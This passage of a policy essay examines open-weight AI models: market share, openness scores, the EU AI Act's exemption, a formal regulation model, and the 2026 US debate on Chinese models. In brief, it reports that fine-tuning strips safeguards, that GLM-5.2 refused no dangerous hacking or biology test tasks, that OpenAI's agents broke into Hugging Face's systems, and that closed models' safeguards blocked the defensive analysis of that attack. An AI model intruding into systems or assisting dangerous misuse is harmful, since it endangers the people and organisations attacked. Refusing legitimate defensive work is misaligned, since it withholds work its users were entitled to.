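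Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average price per token on the gateway also fell by 23.2%. Competition may have forced sellers to cut prices, but the average would also fall if customers moved to cheaper models and no prices changed.

Open models' market share is also hard to measure. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers four measures: turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic. Thomas argues that people use models in so many ways that comparable data covering the whole market are difficult to find. If a hospital runs a free model on its own computers, it adds nothing to the model maker's turnover, and its tokens do not pass through a gateway like Vercel's. A single download may serve thousands of staff or never be used. Web traffic data also leave out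 the hospital's use, as well as every application that reaches a model through an API. Lambert (2026), who compiles data on open-model adoption, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?*

In an antitrust analysis, lawyers normally define a market, measure each firm's share and then assess its power. Thomas expects these steps to merge where shares cannot be calculated, because lawyers then have to examine the effects on competition directly. Thomas recommends more research for this purpose, especially surveys. Researchers could ask Cedar, for instance, what it would do if Alder raised its price by 10%.

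None of these studies tests the Schrepel–Potts score against entry, prices or innovation. The market figures cover models with open weights, which can come with restrictive terms. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 under its own license. Jamison and Yu come closest to a test, but they use their own index, in which the license counts for one-sixth, and they do not estimate the license's effect separately. A direct test could use a model whose developer changed its license after release. The weights would stay the same, so a change in the number of new products and derivative models would be easier to attribute to the license.

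## What openness should mean for competition agencies and lawmakers

Schrepel and Potts end their paper with recommendations. According to Schrepel, some are for policymakers and others for regulators, including antitrust agencies. In the abstract, they are addressed to agencies that want to foster AI commons. The abstract of the 2024 working paper also mentions "focal points" for competition agencies. Neither abstract lists the recommendations, and neither does the introduction.

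### Competition agencies

If licenses are a bottleneck, an agency investigating a model maker should read its license and terms of service as closely as its partnership contracts. It could ask whether a clause keeps labs like Birch from learning from the model, and whether the maker can change the terms after Cedar has built a product on the model. In a merger, it could ask whether the buyer would have reason to release the target's next model on stricter terms. But a restrictive clause is not unlawful in itself, so the agency would usually have to show that the maker has market power and that the clause harms competition.

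Competition agencies have few decisions on AI to guide them. Drexl and Kim (2026), in *AI Innovation Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, contrast the extensive concerns agencies have voiced about AI with an "almost non-existent enforcement practice".

Agencies would also take a risk if they treated Schrepel's optimism about open models as a general reason to leave such models alone. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese developers give weights away to sell the technology around them and make customers dependent on it. A right to fork the model would not help a customer who depends on the developer's cloud service.

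### Schrepel's proposal for lawmakers

In *The Fight for Open Source in Generative AI*, Schrepel separately proposed that policymakers publish an assessment of a planned rule's effects, let industry respond, and answer the responses in public. He does not oppose all regulation, but he worries that rules bring compliance costs that open-source developers, unlike large firms, often cannot afford. If a rule drives open models out of the market, he wants lawmakers to acknowledge the lost competitive pressure and explain why the rule is worth it.

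Two of his examples are mandatory royalties for training data and Sam Altman's call for government licenses for models above a certain capability level. Altman runs OpenAI, which could have obtained such a license more easily than a small open-source project.

The proposal is modest and would work for most kinds of AI rules. But industry is the only outside party with a formal role. Security researchers, authors whose work developers train on, and companies that buy AI services would also know something about the trade-off. Schrepel recognizes another weakness. Policymakers need a reason to take part honestly, and he leaves open what it would be.

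### The exemption in EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties already depend on whether its model counts as open. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build the model into their products. Article 53 lifts both duties if the license lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

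In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission interprets the license condition strictly. A license fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires separate permission above a certain number of users. Developers may require credit and may proportionately restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative about safety clauses, but no more lenient about clauses that protect a developer's business.

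A new model released on Llama 3's terms would fail because of the 700-million-user clause alone. Its developer would have the same documentation duties as a developer that offered its model only through an API, even though almost anyone could download and adapt the new model. Dropping the ban on using the model to improve rivals would bring no legal benefit unless the developer also dropped the user threshold. A model released under Apache 2.0, the license Mixtral uses, would pass.

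A graded score would put the restricted model between the other two and would reward each improvement. But a developer either has to write the documentation or does not, so lawmakers would still need a cut-off, or duties that vary with openness. A cut-off on a total score can also exempt a model with a restrictive license. On the old Radboud leaderboard, any cut-off that exempted Mixtral would have exempted Llama 3.1 too.

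The EU test considers more than the license, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warn against relying on the license alone, but it doesn't require developers to release their training data or code. The exemption encourages developers to share knowledge through open release, but it can also weaken the flow of knowledge to companies like Cedar, because open developers no longer have to give them information from which they might have learned something useful.

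### How a threshold affects developers

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study a regulator who has to draw such a line by setting a threshold θ between 0 and 1. A model counts as open if its openness, ω, is at least θ. The developer of any other model pays p, which Qiu and colleagues call a penalty but which represents the cost of the duties that open models avoid. In the EU, p would be roughly what the exemption saves a developer.

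The other players are a model maker and a company that adapts the model, here Alder and Cedar. They first bargain over how to divide the revenue. Alder then chooses how open to be, and Cedar decides how much to improve the model. If α₀ is the model's performance before Cedar's work and α₁ its performance afterwards, Cedar's best choice is

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2,

where δ is Alder's share of the revenue from a closed model and c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. Cedar's improvement grows with openness in ordinary cases, because access makes adaptation cheaper. It does not depend on how good the model was to begin with.

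Alder's sacrifice depends on the model's performance. A stronger model would have earned more if kept closed, and in the formulas it also costs more to document and release safely. The table applies the formulas to a threshold of 0.2, with revenue equal to performance, an even split (δ = 0.5), running costs of 0.05 and a reputational benefit from openness of 0.1.

| Starting performance (α₀) | Cedar's improvement | Alder's profit if closed, before penalty | Alder's profit at the threshold | Penalty needed for compliance | Cedar's gain from compliance |
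|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.450 | 0.202 | 0.248 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 2.250 | 0.922 | 1.328 | 0.467 |

With the weakest model, Cedar gains more than Alder loses, so dividing the revenue differently could leave both better off. Qiu and colleagues find that both sides can benefit when initial performance is low, because regulation also shifts the bargain in the model maker's favor. With the stronger models, Alder loses more than twice what Cedar gains. Regulation can still produce a better application, but only at Alder's expense.

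A regulator can also set the threshold too high. If θ were 0.5 and α₀ were 1, Alder would lose money by complying at this split. It would keep the model closed and pay any penalty up to 0.45, but withdraw the model if the penalty were higher. The penalty would burden closed developers without making any model more open. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the rules as models improve and scaling penalties to features such as a model's baseline performance.

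This suggests that the EU exemption is a weak incentive for the developer of a leading model, since the saving on documentation is probably small compared with the revenue from selling access. It may matter more to developers with weaker models, or to those who would have released their weights anyway. The analysis covers only vertical dealings with one model maker, so it cannot show whether a threshold brings in rivals. It also reduces openness to a single number. Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness is generally beneficial, but acknowledge that a real regulator would have to consider safety.

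### Conflicts with other goals

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) dispute that assumption. They find conflicts within a single policy goal as well as between goals. Publishing a model's training data, for example, could help Birch learn how to build a better model but also expose personal information in the data. The components also depend on one another, which makes the effect of opening any one of them harder to predict. Nobel and colleagues therefore want to calibrate openness for each component, and they examine liability and competition law separately as ways to do so.

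A score built around the innovation commons can inform part of that decision by indicating how much other developers might learn from the training data. It cannot determine how much weight a lawmaker should give to the people whose information is in the data.

There is also a case against any exemption from legal duties for open models. A novelist whose books a developer copied without permission has the same complaint whether the developer sells the model or gives it away. An exemption makes the novelist bear a loss so that everyone else can benefit. If open models are valuable to the public, a government could support them with grants or computing time and leave the duties in place. Schrepel's point about royalties favors an exemption, since equal duties are easier for rich companies to bear. The EU has compromised by waiving documentation for open models while keeping the copyright duties.

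### The safety objection

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can bypass built-in safeguards by training the model further, and proposes tiers of release that depend on a rigorous risk assessment. Schrepel values forking as protection against a dominant firm, but it also protects malicious users from interference by the developer. Some members of the forum studied in *Open AI in the Wild* believed that companies deliberately release weights early to make later regulation pointless.

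The concern has become more pressing as open models have improved. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites a July report by the UK's AI Security Institute that put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. He also cites research showing that people can quickly remove these models' safeguards. SaferAI, a research group, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the group's test tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*.

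Guillaume Princen, the executive in that title, was speaking for a company that sells closed models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a narrower claim in July, that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Amodei's claim is easier to defend, because publishing the weights of a small model that summarizes documents does not make it dangerous.

Open weights can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware and, Uren reports, finished in hours what would usually take days. The lack of refusals that worried SaferAI was useful here, so openness involves a trade-off even within the goal of security.

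In his 2024 essay, Schrepel does not answer the safety objection. He quotes an OpenAI co-founder's warning that open-source models could make it easy to cause great harm, and presents such warnings as part of a "fear strategy" against a competing technology. But a warning can be true even if the company giving it may well have a commercial motive. The joint paper's abstract and introduction do not discuss misuse. A regulator therefore cannot tell from a high openness score whether a model is safe to release, and two models with identical licenses can differ greatly in what they enable people to do.

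### The American debate of 2026

Both sides of this argument were tested in the United States after Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within days, Axios reported that the Trump administration was again considering measures against Chinese models. As summarized in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the options included procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings instead of a ban. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a government license to use the labs' technology.

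Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. His claim resembles the standard argument for intellectual property. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that Ball misunderstood how markets create value.

The administration complained about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as Birch wanted to do with Alder's. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". In Schrepel and Potts's terms, distillation is a way for knowledge to reach a new competitor, while Kratsios described Moonshot's use of it as theft. Both descriptions can be accurate, which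 is why the terms of access matter.

On 24 July, more than 200 companies and organizations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. They argued that open weights create competition among model makers and in chips, cloud services and applications. They defended distillation as a widely used technique but conceded that unlawful extraction from closed models called for targeted legal remedies. Meta signed, although its Llama 3 license had restricted distillation. OpenAI also signed, despite Ball's remarks. Many signatories sell computing or build applications and would profit from cheaper models, so the letter is better evidence of their interests than of how much competition open weights produce.

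In August the White House showed companies a framework for voluntary testing before release that left out American open-weight models, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan, who said that it covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and that open-weight models might face review later if they made a leap in capability. The administration did not publish the framework, and in October it was still unclear which models it covered, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*. Without the text, outsiders could not tell whether models with downloadable weights but a restrictive license would qualify for the exemption. The public exchange that Schrepel proposed could not take place either, because there was no published rule or assessment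 to respond to.

Uren had expected the government to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had neither done so nor issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. Zhou describes a more limited response of procurement bans, support for American open models, and technical defenses by companies such as Anthropic. On 4 November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether the government could implement one.

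If Cedar's alternative to Alder was a Chinese model, a ban could have taken it away, however permissive its license. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* predicts that bans would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. It compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. A ban would also do little about copies already in circulation, such as those of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after such a release only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.
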